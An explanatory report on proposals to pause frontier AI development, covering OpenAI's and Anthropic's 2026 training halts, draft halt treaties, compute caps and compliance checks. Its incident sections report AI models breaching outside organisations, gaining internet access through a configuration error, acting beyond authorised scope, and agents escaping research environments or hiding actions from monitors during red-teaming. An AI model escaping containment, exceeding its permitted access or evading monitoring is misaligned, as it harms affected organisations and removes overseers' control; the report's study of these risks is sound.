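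Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that OpenAI may be the first frontier company to commit to slowing one of its own models over cyber risks. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily.

If Astra was Critical, a strict reading of the framework would have required OpenAI to stop developing it altogether until the new standard was ready. OpenAI's pause was only partial. The company could reply that it had only failed to rule out the Critical level, and that it was already introducing stricter controls. Both readings are defensible, and OpenAI chooses between them because the framework is its own policy.

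OpenAI took another 25 days to confirm that the model was Critical, and announced the designation in *Path to Astra* (2026) on 1 September. In tests, the model had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI said in the same announcement that its safeguards were good enough for release. It began releasing the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, but limited the most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers.

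The formal finding that Astra was Critical therefore did not halt any work. OpenAI had already held work back when it suspected the danger, and by the time it was sure, it believed it had dealt with it. Acting on suspicion seems better than letting training continue while institutes run their tests, as happened in the hypothetical Heron case. A treaty could follow OpenAI's approach by ordering an interim halt when evaluators can no longer rule out a dangerous capability, then using the slower tests to determine whether the halt should continue.

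OpenAI's grounds for releasing Astra are harder to assess because its announcement did not state what scores would have prevented release, so a reader cannot tell whether Astra passed comfortably or only just. OpenAI did report large improvements over GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to get around its cyber restrictions, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards, such as automated filters and closer monitoring of risky accounts, are meant to catch what the model does not refuse. In a simulation based on the hardest tasks from an earlier cyber test, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into the surrounding systems 56% of the time, and Astra never did.

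OpenAI was also changing the rule while applying it. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that on 18 August the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. It had expected to update the framework before a model became Critical, but it already had a model that might be Critical.

### Thresholds stopped less than incidents did

The table groups the 2026 halts by cause. Most affected reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and the training software rewards success. The last row concerns pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns from a very large dataset.

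| Company | What stopped | Cause | How long |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release | Mainly the July incident | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | Work on Astra that fell short of the new security controls | Threshold | From 7 August; much of it still paused on 18 August |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Incident and threshold | At least ten days, until 28 August |
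| Anthropic | External cyber evaluations and riskier reinforcement learning | Apparently incidents | Several weeks for the training |
| OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Incident on 20 September | 11 days |
| OpenAI | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor behaviour in internal tests | No end date announced in September |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | A higher standard of its own | At least six weeks, from November |

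The causes of the two-week pause are slightly unclear. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both the July break-in at Hugging Face, which did not involve Astra, and the early evidence about Astra. *Path to Astra*, published two weeks later, links the pause only to the break-in. The break-in seems to have mattered more, since OpenAI's immediate response was to stop frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet.

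The Preparedness Framework did not require OpenAI to stop. OpenAI has promised only to check the information and review the safeguards if they appear to be failing. It probably stopped because a break-in at another company is much harder to explain away than a test score.

In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured evaluations. It said in an August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

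#### The September pause has ended

On 20 September, a model that OpenAI was training used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. It restarted on 1 October and announced the restart on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents succeeded by exploiting previously unknown software flaws and mistakes in OpenAI's configuration. The company fixed these and tightened its network restrictions. It reported finding no route that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, according to a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The statement does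 not rule out routes that are harder to exploit.

OpenAI alone decided that these repairs were enough. METR and Redwood Research, another organisation that evaluates AI safety, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but in late October, three weeks after training resumed, the two organisations had still not verified the fixes.

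IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report, describes a "control room" system with which OpenAI can cut off further output from its research models within 35 seconds of an order to stop. Deciding whether to stop can take longer. Under the procedure the company described in August, staff had up to half an hour after an urgent alert to establish that it was a false alarm before they were expected to pause the activity.

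If a treaty used incidents as its trigger, the parties would not have to agree on what counts as "meaningful uplift", but they would have to agree on how severe an incident must be. By October OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and a treaty triggered by every such case would halt development repeatedly. The parties would also depend on prompt reports from the company whose model was involved, which would have an obvious reason to delay.

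#### GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic's delay

A company may also halt a release because of how its model behaves, rather than because of a capability threshold or an outside incident. In September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. A Critical designation concerns what a model can do, so a treaty with triggers only for dangerous capabilities might have let the release go ahead.

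Anthropic moved the start of its next pretraining run from November to January, according to a 30 November essay by Amodei quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). The company wanted to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision.

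Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause, but it later reported one of the longest training delays of the year. It had said in April that it remained free to pause even where its policy did not require it. The delay is some evidence that companies will slow down without an obligation. It is also a reason to be careful about crediting OpenAI's pauses to its written rule, since OpenAI might have paused anyway.

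### What the companies now ask for

Both companies say they want rules for the whole industry. In June 2026, Anthropic called for an option to pause. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches, describes Anthropic's pledge at the time as applying only if every competitor did the same.

Amodei went further on 12 September in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators without waiting for other companies. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed and promised to match that commitment. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, according to ETV Bharat, and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety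 and security concerns. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had already said at Davos that he would support a pause if others joined it.

The essay of 30 November is a sequel, pitched as "Part Two" according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Tech Trenches recounts that Amodei asks Congress to make every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to build the next one. Anthropic will wait 14 days in the meantime, with an exemption for safety, security and alignment research. The proposed waiting period is a small unconditional pause, because it would apply to each new generation of models whether or not anyone had found a model dangerous, and it would end on a fixed date.

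On the same day, OpenAI made a proposal much closer to a conditional treaty. РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* (2026) reports that developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each new capability threshold, and would first have to show that they could monitor their systems' behaviour well enough. The proposal places the burden of proof on the developer, whereas the Conditional AI Safety Treaty is ambiguous about who bears it.

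OpenAI also wants limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. These limits could rise as safety measures and human capabilities improve. OpenAI suggests tracking progress partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is easy to measure during training, unlike the results of a trial with novices in a laboratory. OpenAI accepts that measures of intelligence do not show whether people can control a system, so officials might use perplexity to decide when to demand proof of safety, but they could not treat it as that proof.

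### Self-interest, or a race nobody can leave?

Tech Trenches argues that these appeals are good for business. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, eleven days before Amodei announced the delay. The company had disclosed the delay as a risk to investors in its share prospectus of 26 October. Only Anthropic knows when pretraining was originally due to start, and it alone decides when the security work is finished. Meanwhile, it released new versions of its commercial models on 22 September and 9 November. Its shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement, although index funds had to buy them that day for unrelated reasons.

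The prospectus also counts in Anthropic's favour because a false statement in it would carry legal risk. For that reason, even Tech Trenches believes the company delayed something. Outsiders cannot check how much the delay hurt the company. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in so close a race, and adds that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models.

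In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped important training for days or weeks while competitors continued, which shows that the companies' main defence, that no firm can stop alone, is too strong. Anthropic also held back its Mythos model from February to June. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei later wrote that this had probably used up much of a lead of several months. A company can apparently pause without falling behind if the pause is shorter than its lead. The defence is much more convincing for a pause of a year, which would leave any of these companies behind.

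Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* argues that Anthropic helps create the race it complains about. The company says it builds frontier models partly so that competitors will copy its safety practices. Mowshowitz thinks this also makes them race harder, and that Anthropic could set the same example from second place. If he is right, competition makes it hard for Anthropic to stop, but Anthropic is partly to blame for that competition.

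The companies' motives are probably mixed, but a government can judge their proposals without settling that question, because a self-interested company can still propose a good rule. The more useful test is whether the rule would let someone else stop the company when it wanted to continue. A mandatory 60-day wait would pass, provided officials could check when the company had finished training and what it then used the model for. A duty to show adequate safeguards would pass only if someone other than the company judged whether they were adequate.

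### Stopping by choice and stopping under orders

One developer noticed a dangerous capability within days and held back some work before being certain, which is the most encouraging part of this record for a conditional treaty. The least encouraging part is that Anthropic removed its obligation before it had to act on it, and OpenAI was revising its framework just as a model reached the top threshold. A treaty could make such changes harder and could bind competitors, which is the condition that Anthropic says was missing.

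Whether companies would then accept much longer pauses is still a guess. The companies chose every halt in the table, and no outside body could have compelled or prolonged one. Nothing that OpenAI or Anthropic did in 2026 comes close to testing the hard case for a treaty, in which a company's leaders sincerely believe that their model is safe, an institute disagrees, and a government must stop training for months while a foreign competitor claims to have stopped too.

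## How a treaty that halts frontier development at once would work

An outright halt applies to every model it covers, so a company and an institute don't have to agree on whether a particular one is dangerous enough to stop. Inspectors mainly need to know how much computation went into training it. The most detailed draft of such a treaty is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), by four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Its fifteen articles would stop the development of more capable general-purpose AI until someone can build superintelligence safely. The researchers think the halt might have to last for decades.

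The draft treaty uses an extreme definition of superintelligence, an AI that could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". No regulator could test for that, so the draft presumes that anyone who exceeds its training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. This presumption largely answers Dean Ball's complaint that a ban would rest on an unworkable definition. It also confirms his suspicion that a ban would stop the next ordinary model, because the limits are well below the amount of training used for models that companies already sell.

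### Two governments in charge

The US and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council, which would decide by consensus and initially have only those two members. A Coalition Technical Body under the Council would maintain the technical rules, and either country could veto its decisions. Other states could join the agreement without getting a seat on the Council, and amendments would take effect for all of them once the Council's members agreed. A state could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment.

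Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement because it reflects who leads in AI. They estimate that if the US paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years. Everyone therefore has to stop, but the rules can change faster if only a few governments have to agree. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, would need a special arrangement. It is not a party to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but accepts nuclear inspections under an agreement with the US and the International Atomic Energy Agency, and the draft's notes suggest a similar arrangement for chips.

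### What developers could still train

The limits depend on training compute and on whether the model existed before the agreement. The last column shows how long the training would take on sixteen H100s, Nvidia chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

| Training | Rule | Time on sixteen H100s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New model, up to 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval | Up to a week |
| New model, 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Report, approval and monitoring | A week to two years |
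| New model, above 10^24 FLOP | Banned | More than two years |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP | Banned | More than ten weeks |

In the monitored band, a developer must submit its code, its data and an estimate of the computation. Inspectors from both the United States and China must be at the facility and approve the run in writing. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* estimates that a run of 10^24 FLOP would cost around a million dollars, so a run of 10^22 FLOP should cost roughly $10,000. A Brazilian university would need permission from the United States and China for an experiment of that size.

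The Technical Body could also pause a monitored run, or a whole class of runs, if it saw "worrisome" capabilities or behaviour. The agreement therefore works like a conditional pause below the cap, with a trigger as vague as those in other proposals. The Technical Body could make exceptions above the cap for uses such as self-driving vehicles, medical technology and safety evaluations.

People could keep using existing models. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP and had publicly released the weights of many of them. Scher and colleagues think that nobody could stop people from using the released models, but that states could stop large modifications. The limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training is about 3% of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train DeepSeek-V3. Because the limit applies to each run, negotiators would also need a rule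 for developers who train the same model repeatedly.

Within 120 days, each state would have to find every cluster with more computing power than sixteen H100s and place it in a facility open to inspectors. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a data centre and use them remotely. Companies could then keep running their existing models, and monitored factories could keep making AI chips.

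Nobody knows how much compute superintelligence would require. MIRI describes its cap of 10^24 FLOP as a gamble that this is too little to build superintelligence with the algorithms and data available when the agreement starts.

### Which models each cap would have caught

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) would also ban training above 10^24 FLOP, a level that the companion paper *Taking control* describes as "around the size of ChatGPT". Its ban is much stricter on existing models than MIRI's, because it covers possession and use as well as training. Keeping a copy of DeepSeek-R1 (4 × 10^24 FLOP) or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (5 × 10^24 FLOP), both of which anyone can download, would become illegal on the first day. The proposal would also ban human-level AI, however little compute it takes. That would help if compute turned out to be a poor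 guide to capability, but officials would again have to decide what counts as human-level.

The two drafts also count FLOP differently. Miotti and Wasil define a FLOP as an operation on 32-bit numbers, but developers now mostly train with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, so a company's lawyers could dispute which operations count. Scher and colleagues use the higher of the 16-bit equivalent and the total number of operations.

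The campaign group PauseAI (2024) would forbid training any general AI system more powerful than GPT-4 unless its safety "can be guaranteed". A model counts as more powerful if it has more than 10^12 parameters, takes more than 10^25 FLOP to train, or is expected to exceed GPT-4's capabilities. An international agency would also have to approve training runs for smaller models, perhaps those with a billion parameters or more. Tests for dangerous capabilities would help determine which finished models companies could deploy, but PauseAI warns against relying entirely on them. The group wants every UN member to sign the treaty.

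| Proposal | Training stops above | Existing models above that line | What happens to existing models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | GPT-4, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-120B and dozens more | People may use them and train them a little further |
| Miotti and Wasil | 10^24 FLOP | The same | Nobody may use or possess them |
| PauseAI | 10^25 FLOP, 10^12 parameters or GPT-4's expected capabilities | GPT-4 and others, about 30 in all by 2025 on the FLOP criterion | The agency approves deployments |

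The count of about 30 comes from MIRI's *Summary* (May 2026), which identifies GPT-4 as the first model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. PauseAI's FLOP limit would therefore have blocked GPT-4, although the group wants to stop only systems more powerful than GPT-4. DeepSeek-R1 falls below that limit, so only PauseAI's test of expected capabilities could have blocked it.

### How long a fixed cap would hold

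All of these caps would allow more capable models as algorithms improve. Suppose the largest published training run used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, 500 times the MIRI cap. If training becomes 3 times as efficient each year, a run at the cap would match the model from that run after about 5.7 years (log 500 ÷ log 3).

Scher and colleagues take the rate of 3 from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and others. MIRI adds that more recent data suggest much faster progress, so the table also includes a rate of 6, as well as the rate of 2.5 that Bengio and colleagues use. The last column gives the time until a developer could match the largest model with 10^22 FLOP, a training run small enough to need no approval.

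| Yearly efficiency gain | Time until 10^24 FLOP is enough | Time until 10^22 FLOP is enough |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.5 times | 6.8 years | 11.8 years |
| 3 times | 5.7 years | 9.8 years |
| 6 times | 3.5 years | 6.0 years |

These figures could be too pessimistic, because the measured rates come from years in which companies spent heavily on AI research, and a halt would remove much of that incentive. They could also be too optimistic, because progress can come in jumps. Ho and others estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2. Another such invention would shorten the 5.7 years to about 3.9. Developers can also improve a finished model's results by giving it more computation when it answers questions, and a cap on training does not count that computation.

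A commenter in the forum discussion *Is pausing AI possible* guesses that a strictly enforced compute threshold would slow AI development by a factor of only two to four. Progress would continue through more efficient software and through training spread across many sites.

A fixed cap weakens by itself, so the obvious remedy is to keep lowering it. Miotti and Wasil would have states consider doing so at least once a year. In the MIRI draft, the head of the Technical Body can lower the cap immediately if waiting would pose a security risk, but the new limit lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it, and either country can veto approval. The draft's notes present this consensus requirement as a safeguard against pressure to weaken the rules. However, it also lets a government that wants looser rules get them by vetoing each reduction.

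Lowering the cap also means monitoring ever smaller groups of chips. If efficiency triples each year, inspectors who start with clusters of sixteen H100s would need to monitor clusters of about five after one year, fewer than two after two years, and anything with a fifth of an H100's power after four. According to MIRI, an H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so by then inspectors would be monitoring home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could do this and think it would be wrong to try.

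### Banning the research that makes training cheaper

To avoid having to inspect home computers, Scher and colleagues want to slow the efficiency gains themselves. Their draft restricts research in four areas:

- methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train
- ways of spreading training across scattered sites, or of getting around the compute limits
- advances in the manufacture of AI chips
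- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

The Technical Body would sort this work into "controlled" research, which states must monitor, and "banned" research, which nobody may do. States could not fund, publish or teach banned research. The restrictions could later extend to other approaches, such as AI modelled on the brain. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would stay legal if it did not advance general capabilities.

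That last condition would be difficult to apply. In 2017, Google researchers presented the transformer as a better way to translate text, which sounds like a particular application. An official reviewing their paper before publication would have had to foresee that the same design would lead to GPT-4. Officials who misjudged such papers could allow a major advance in general AI or ban a tool that only translates text.

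#### Who would have to be watched

Research is also much harder to monitor than chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. That is few enough to track, and the draft treaty would let American and Chinese officials interview researchers, follow where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, roughly a million work for the relevant hardware companies, and 4.8 million have taken one well-known online course in machine learning.

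Monitoring training runs would provide an indirect check on illegal research. Developers could use only techniques on an approved list, so a new method in their code would be evidence of a violation. Nobody would inspect the code for runs below 10^22 FLOP. Scher and colleagues concede that a new approach to AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary hardware, and that some progress may continue despite the ban.

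A ban could still help a lot even if some of the banned research continued. If it cut the yearly efficiency gain from 3 times to 1.5 times, the 5.7 years would become about 15. Most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs, so governments could have a large effect by ending funding and publication in the banned areas. The ban would do less against a secret state project, which would not need that funding or the ability to publish.

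Another difficulty is that existing models could do some of the banned research. Scher and colleagues wrote that, as of August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem capable of advancing the field substantially. By February 2026, Anthropic was finding it difficult to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could automate AI research. If a permitted model can do banned research, inspectors have to check what people ask it to do as well as whether anyone is training a new one. Such monitoring is much more intrusive, and Scher and colleagues had hoped to avoid it by halting early.

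#### Can a government ban an idea?

Scher and colleagues accept that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea". Their closest precedent is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone creates it, even if they work outside government. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether this violates the right to free speech. It might have in 1979, when the government tried to stop a magazine from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case.

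The comparison with nuclear weapons also understates how many people a ban would affect. Few civilians needed to know how to design a warhead, whereas companies and universities around the world use machine learning for ordinary work. A gentler precedent in the draft is a centre founded in 1994 that gave former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful jobs. A similar centre for AI researchers would be easier to accept than prison, but governments would have to compete with AI companies' salaries.

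PauseAI suggests a narrower restriction on publishing algorithms that make training much more efficient. Researchers could still work in private, so companies could keep improving their methods. The group also suggests limiting advances in computing hardware.

### What a halt would cost

The first drawback of a halt is losing whatever better AI would have achieved. Scher and colleagues reply that people would keep today's models and could still build specialised ones. This reduces the loss, but problems that only a more capable general system could solve would remain unsolved for as long as the halt lasted, possibly for decades.

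Companies and investors would also lose a great deal. AI companies could sell access to their current models but could not train successors, which are largely what investors pay for. In its share prospectus, Anthropic disclosed a delay of weeks as a risk to investors. Chip designers could not legally improve their AI chips, and the Executive Council could limit how many chips factories made each year. If the US government took control of privately owned chips, the Constitution would require it to compensate the owners, so taxpayers would bear part of the cost. The United States would also give up its technological lead, and foreign inspectors might learn commercial or military secrets.

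Scher and colleagues concede most of these drawbacks but argue that the alternative is worse. They think even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify a halt, since regulators in the nuclear industry and elsewhere impose strict rules to prevent far less likely and far less deadly accidents. They cite a survey of people who had published at top AI conferences, in which 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task. Most respondents put the chance lower. The argument still holds at 1%, though someone who accepts that figure may prefer a less burdensome policy that removes most of the risk.

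#### Power over research and computing

The same rules would give governments new powers to track chips, inspect training runs and question scientists. Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse these powers, but argue that without an agreement a private company will probably build superintelligence, which could leave one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology in the world. They also suggest narrow legal authority, transparency and controls shared between countries to limit abuse.

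This argument is persuasive for someone who expects superintelligence soon and thinks people could control it. If superintelligence is far off, the halt would create the surveillance long before it prevented any concentration of power. The suggested safeguards also depend on the governments that would hold the powers, and one of the two governments that would run the agreement already monitors its citizens extensively and tolerates little dissent.

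Scher and colleagues considered a stricter plan in which states would shut down chip production and destroy existing AI chips. A violator would then have to build a chip industry before it could build superintelligence, which would lengthen the breakout time (the time between starting to cheat and succeeding). They rejected this plan because people would lose the use of existing AI, and because they think inspectors can monitor chips well enough.

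### Waiting for the political will

Scher and colleagues state that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist. As of mid-2025, they judged that neither the US nor China was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) repeat that the political will is missing in the version published in conference proceedings in July 2026.

MIRI replies that many policies lack support until a crisis or a public campaign suddenly creates it. It suggests that the US and China start with small steps, such as promising not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure and notifying each other of major training runs. Miotti, who now runs the campaign group ControlAI, called for an international prohibition on superintelligence in a June 2026 essay for Persuasion, but saw "minimal appetite in Washington for international cooperation". He also warned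 that better algorithms and chips could make monitoring impossible within a few years.

A late agreement would therefore need stricter limits than an early one. MIRI chose its cap on the rough assumption that the agreement would take effect within one to two years. If a crisis created the political will only after five years, and efficiency tripled each year until then, a training run of 10^24 FLOP could achieve what took about 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP when MIRI chose the number. To keep the original level of protection, negotiators would have to lower the cap to about 4 × 10^21 FLOP, which sixteen H100s could reach in three days.

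## Checking compliance and responding to violations

A cap on training is hard to enforce if inspectors cannot find the clusters that could be used to exceed it. Under an outright halt, each government needs to know that nobody in any other country is doing a large training run, so it has to know where the world's AI chips are and roughly what they are being used for.

A conditional treaty needs most of the same knowledge as an outright halt, because a developer could avoid the trigger by never registering its model. It also needs access to models during training, and other countries have to be able to repeat the tests or trust the results. Once the trigger is met, governments need to stop the work quickly. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from a UN scientific advisory board, lists claims that one party might want to check about another, including the properties of a training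 run, the safety tests applied to a model and their results, how people use the model, and how much computing power went into it. An outright halt depends mainly on checking computing power, while a conditional treaty could require checking every claim on the list.

### Finding the chips

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare the compliance checks in eight proposed agreements. (Barten also helped write the Conditional AI Safety Treaty.) They divide the work into tracking new chips, finding existing ones, and making sure monitored chips aren't used for anything forbidden. They expect the search for existing chips to fail first, as training becomes more efficient and smaller clusters become dangerous.

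#### Sales records

New chips are relatively easy to track because few companies make their main components. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the advanced logic in AI chips, and only three firms make the fast memory that the chips need. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on MIRI's draft treaty, estimates that about three factories produce the logic. Inspectors could record every chip there and follow it to a monitored data centre. *The Closing Window* (2026) also finds that tracking new chips is considerably easier than tracking those that companies have already sold.

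For existing chips, governments would start with sales and tax records. Chips are expensive, so businesses have a strong reason to declare them and deduct the cost from their taxes. Koopmanschap and Barten use figures from Epoch AI, a research organisation that has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch attributes another 1.12 million to China. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. If 1% of those were in secret facilities, that would be about 34,000 chips.

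On these figures, China has about 5.5% of the world's frontier chips, although smuggled chips and computing power rented abroad could make its real share larger. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, says in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that all of China has less hardware than OpenAI. A few American companies therefore hold most of the chips an agreement would have to cover. This makes the chips easier to find, but it also means the US would have the most to switch off.

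Ownership records do not always show where a chip is. The facilities Epoch has located hold only 15% of all AI chips, though it looked only for large sites that it could confirm from public sources. Intelligence agencies could presumably locate many more.

#### Satellites and electricity

Satellites reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. Cooling equipment is the main feature that distinguishes them from warehouses. Satellites may miss smaller data centres, yet 10,000 H100s could reach MIRI's training cap in about 28 hours.

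Electricity records have a similar limit, because small clusters do not stand out in them. According to Scher, one H100 uses about as much power as an average home, so a cluster of 50,000 uses about as much as a town. MIRI's draft requires monitoring of any cluster larger than sixteen, which could use little more power than sixteen homes. To find clusters that small, governments would depend on honest owners, whistleblowers and challenge inspections, in which one country asks inspectors to visit a suspicious site in another. The Chemical Weapons Convention already allows such inspections. Scher concedes that it is unclear whether anyone could find the smaller data centres.

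### Checking what the chips are doing

#### Cloud reports

Many developers rent their chips from cloud companies, which already measure each customer's computing use for billing. A government could require these companies to verify customers' identities and report large training runs. This would need a new law more than new technology. Five of the eight proposals include reports of computing use, but only two include identity checks by cloud companies. Neither requirement would reveal a secret run in a company's own data centre, and a customer could split a run between several providers.

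#### Inspectors

Seven of the eight proposals would send inspectors to data centres. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* would also put American and Chinese inspectors inside the AI companies, with broad physical access and permission to read internal messages and work logs. It argues that this could be done now because it requires people rather than new technology.

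That seems right for companies that everyone knows about, and it would help a conditional treaty more than any other method here. A Chinese inspector who could watch the tests at OpenAI would not have to take an American institute's word for the results. But the inspector would also learn how OpenAI trains its models. China could immediately use that knowledge in its own training runs under a conditional treaty, while an outright halt would make this illegal, at least above the cap.

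#### Checks built into chips

Mechanisms built into chips could replace some of the inspectors' work while revealing less. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), which grew out of a workshop of hardware, machine learning and policy researchers, describes chips that could report how much computing a training run used, what data went into it and which techniques the developer applied. Under other proposals, chips would work only while they had a valid licence, or there would be a limit on how fast they could exchange data with chips outside a small group. Such a limit would hinder the training of large models, which requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, but would still allow chips to answer users' questions.

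Chip-based methods are the least ready. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) reports that chip-level enforcement consists largely of "policy proposals rather than buildable microarchitecture". MIRI warns that a well-resourced attacker could extract the secret key from a current chip and use it to fake the chip's location. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), nobody makes chips with built-in networking limits yet, and new designs take years to reach the market and longer to replace old ones. Start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on machines spread across continents, using ordinary internet connections. If that method works for much larger models, networking limits will matter less.

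#### Telling training from ordinary use

The chips that train models can also run them, an activity called inference. A country could claim that a huge data centre was only answering customers' questions while it secretly trained a model there. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* argues that inspectors would need at least one of these safeguards before they could be confident of slowing training much:

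- proof that more than 95% of a chip's computation or memory is accounted for
- wiping the chips' memory every few minutes, so that a secret training run would lose its progress
- recomputing the chips' outputs so thoroughly that less than 0.01% of their capacity could carry hidden data

Its author knows of no prototype that meets any of these standards.

If inspectors know where a data centre is but cannot tell what it is doing, they can still stop a dangerous run by having the power cut, which Koopmanschap and Barten treat as the reliable last resort. Better verification would mainly allow ordinary AI services to keep running during a halt. Without it, governments might have to choose between trusting a rival's data centres and asking the rival to switch them off, which would disrupt every business that depends on them.

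### Does a conditional treaty have to build the halt first?

MIRI's draft gives states 120 days to find their chip clusters and put them under monitoring. Heron, the hypothetical model from earlier, took only 116 days to train. If governments began looking for chips after an institute had found a model dangerous, another company could train a comparable model before they finished.

Legal powers also have to exist beforehand. *The Law of Stop* (2026) surveyed forty instruments that bear on AI and found provisions for halting in only seven. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want companies to redirect work away from the riskiest research if automated AI development crosses a danger threshold, which is similar to a conditional pause but milder. They are unsure whether slowing down in this way would do more good than harm. But they say it will be "impossible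 to implement" unless the US prepares now, and they want the US to fund verification technology in the meantime.

Before a trigger, states would not need to close chip factories or move small clusters into monitored buildings. They could also start with a crude halt and refine it later. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests ordering companies to use all their computing power on inference for outside customers until better rules are ready. A government could check this at home using auditors and the companies' bills, but a foreign rival that distrusted both would want a kind of proof that nobody has yet developed.

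When a test triggers a halt under a conditional treaty, at least one company already has a model, perhaps unfinished, that an institute considers dangerous. An early outright halt avoids this problem. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) points out that once someone has trained a dangerous system, rules about training are less relevant and governments have to control its use. They would need to secure every copy of the model's weights or have them deleted, then check that nobody was running one in secret.

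A conditional treaty spares companies the cost of stopping until there is evidence that they should, but governments would have to accept most of the inspections from the start. The US and China might find the inspections hard to justify at home while their companies were still racing each other.

### A pause built into the chips

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions published a working paper on what they call a hardwired pause. Chip factories would switch from making chips that can train frontier models to making "inference-only" chips. These would restrict certain operations that training requires, so they could run existing models but could not practically train new ones. Some could have an approved model's design and weights built into their circuits. States would phase out the old chips as the new ones arrived.

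In *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, an article that Mint published in English, Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, who co-wrote the paper, say that the pause could last "a decade or more", depending on factors such as how quickly training becomes more efficient. Wesley Holliday, a philosopher at Berkeley, says in the Nautilus interview that the full ten years assume that both the US and China take part.

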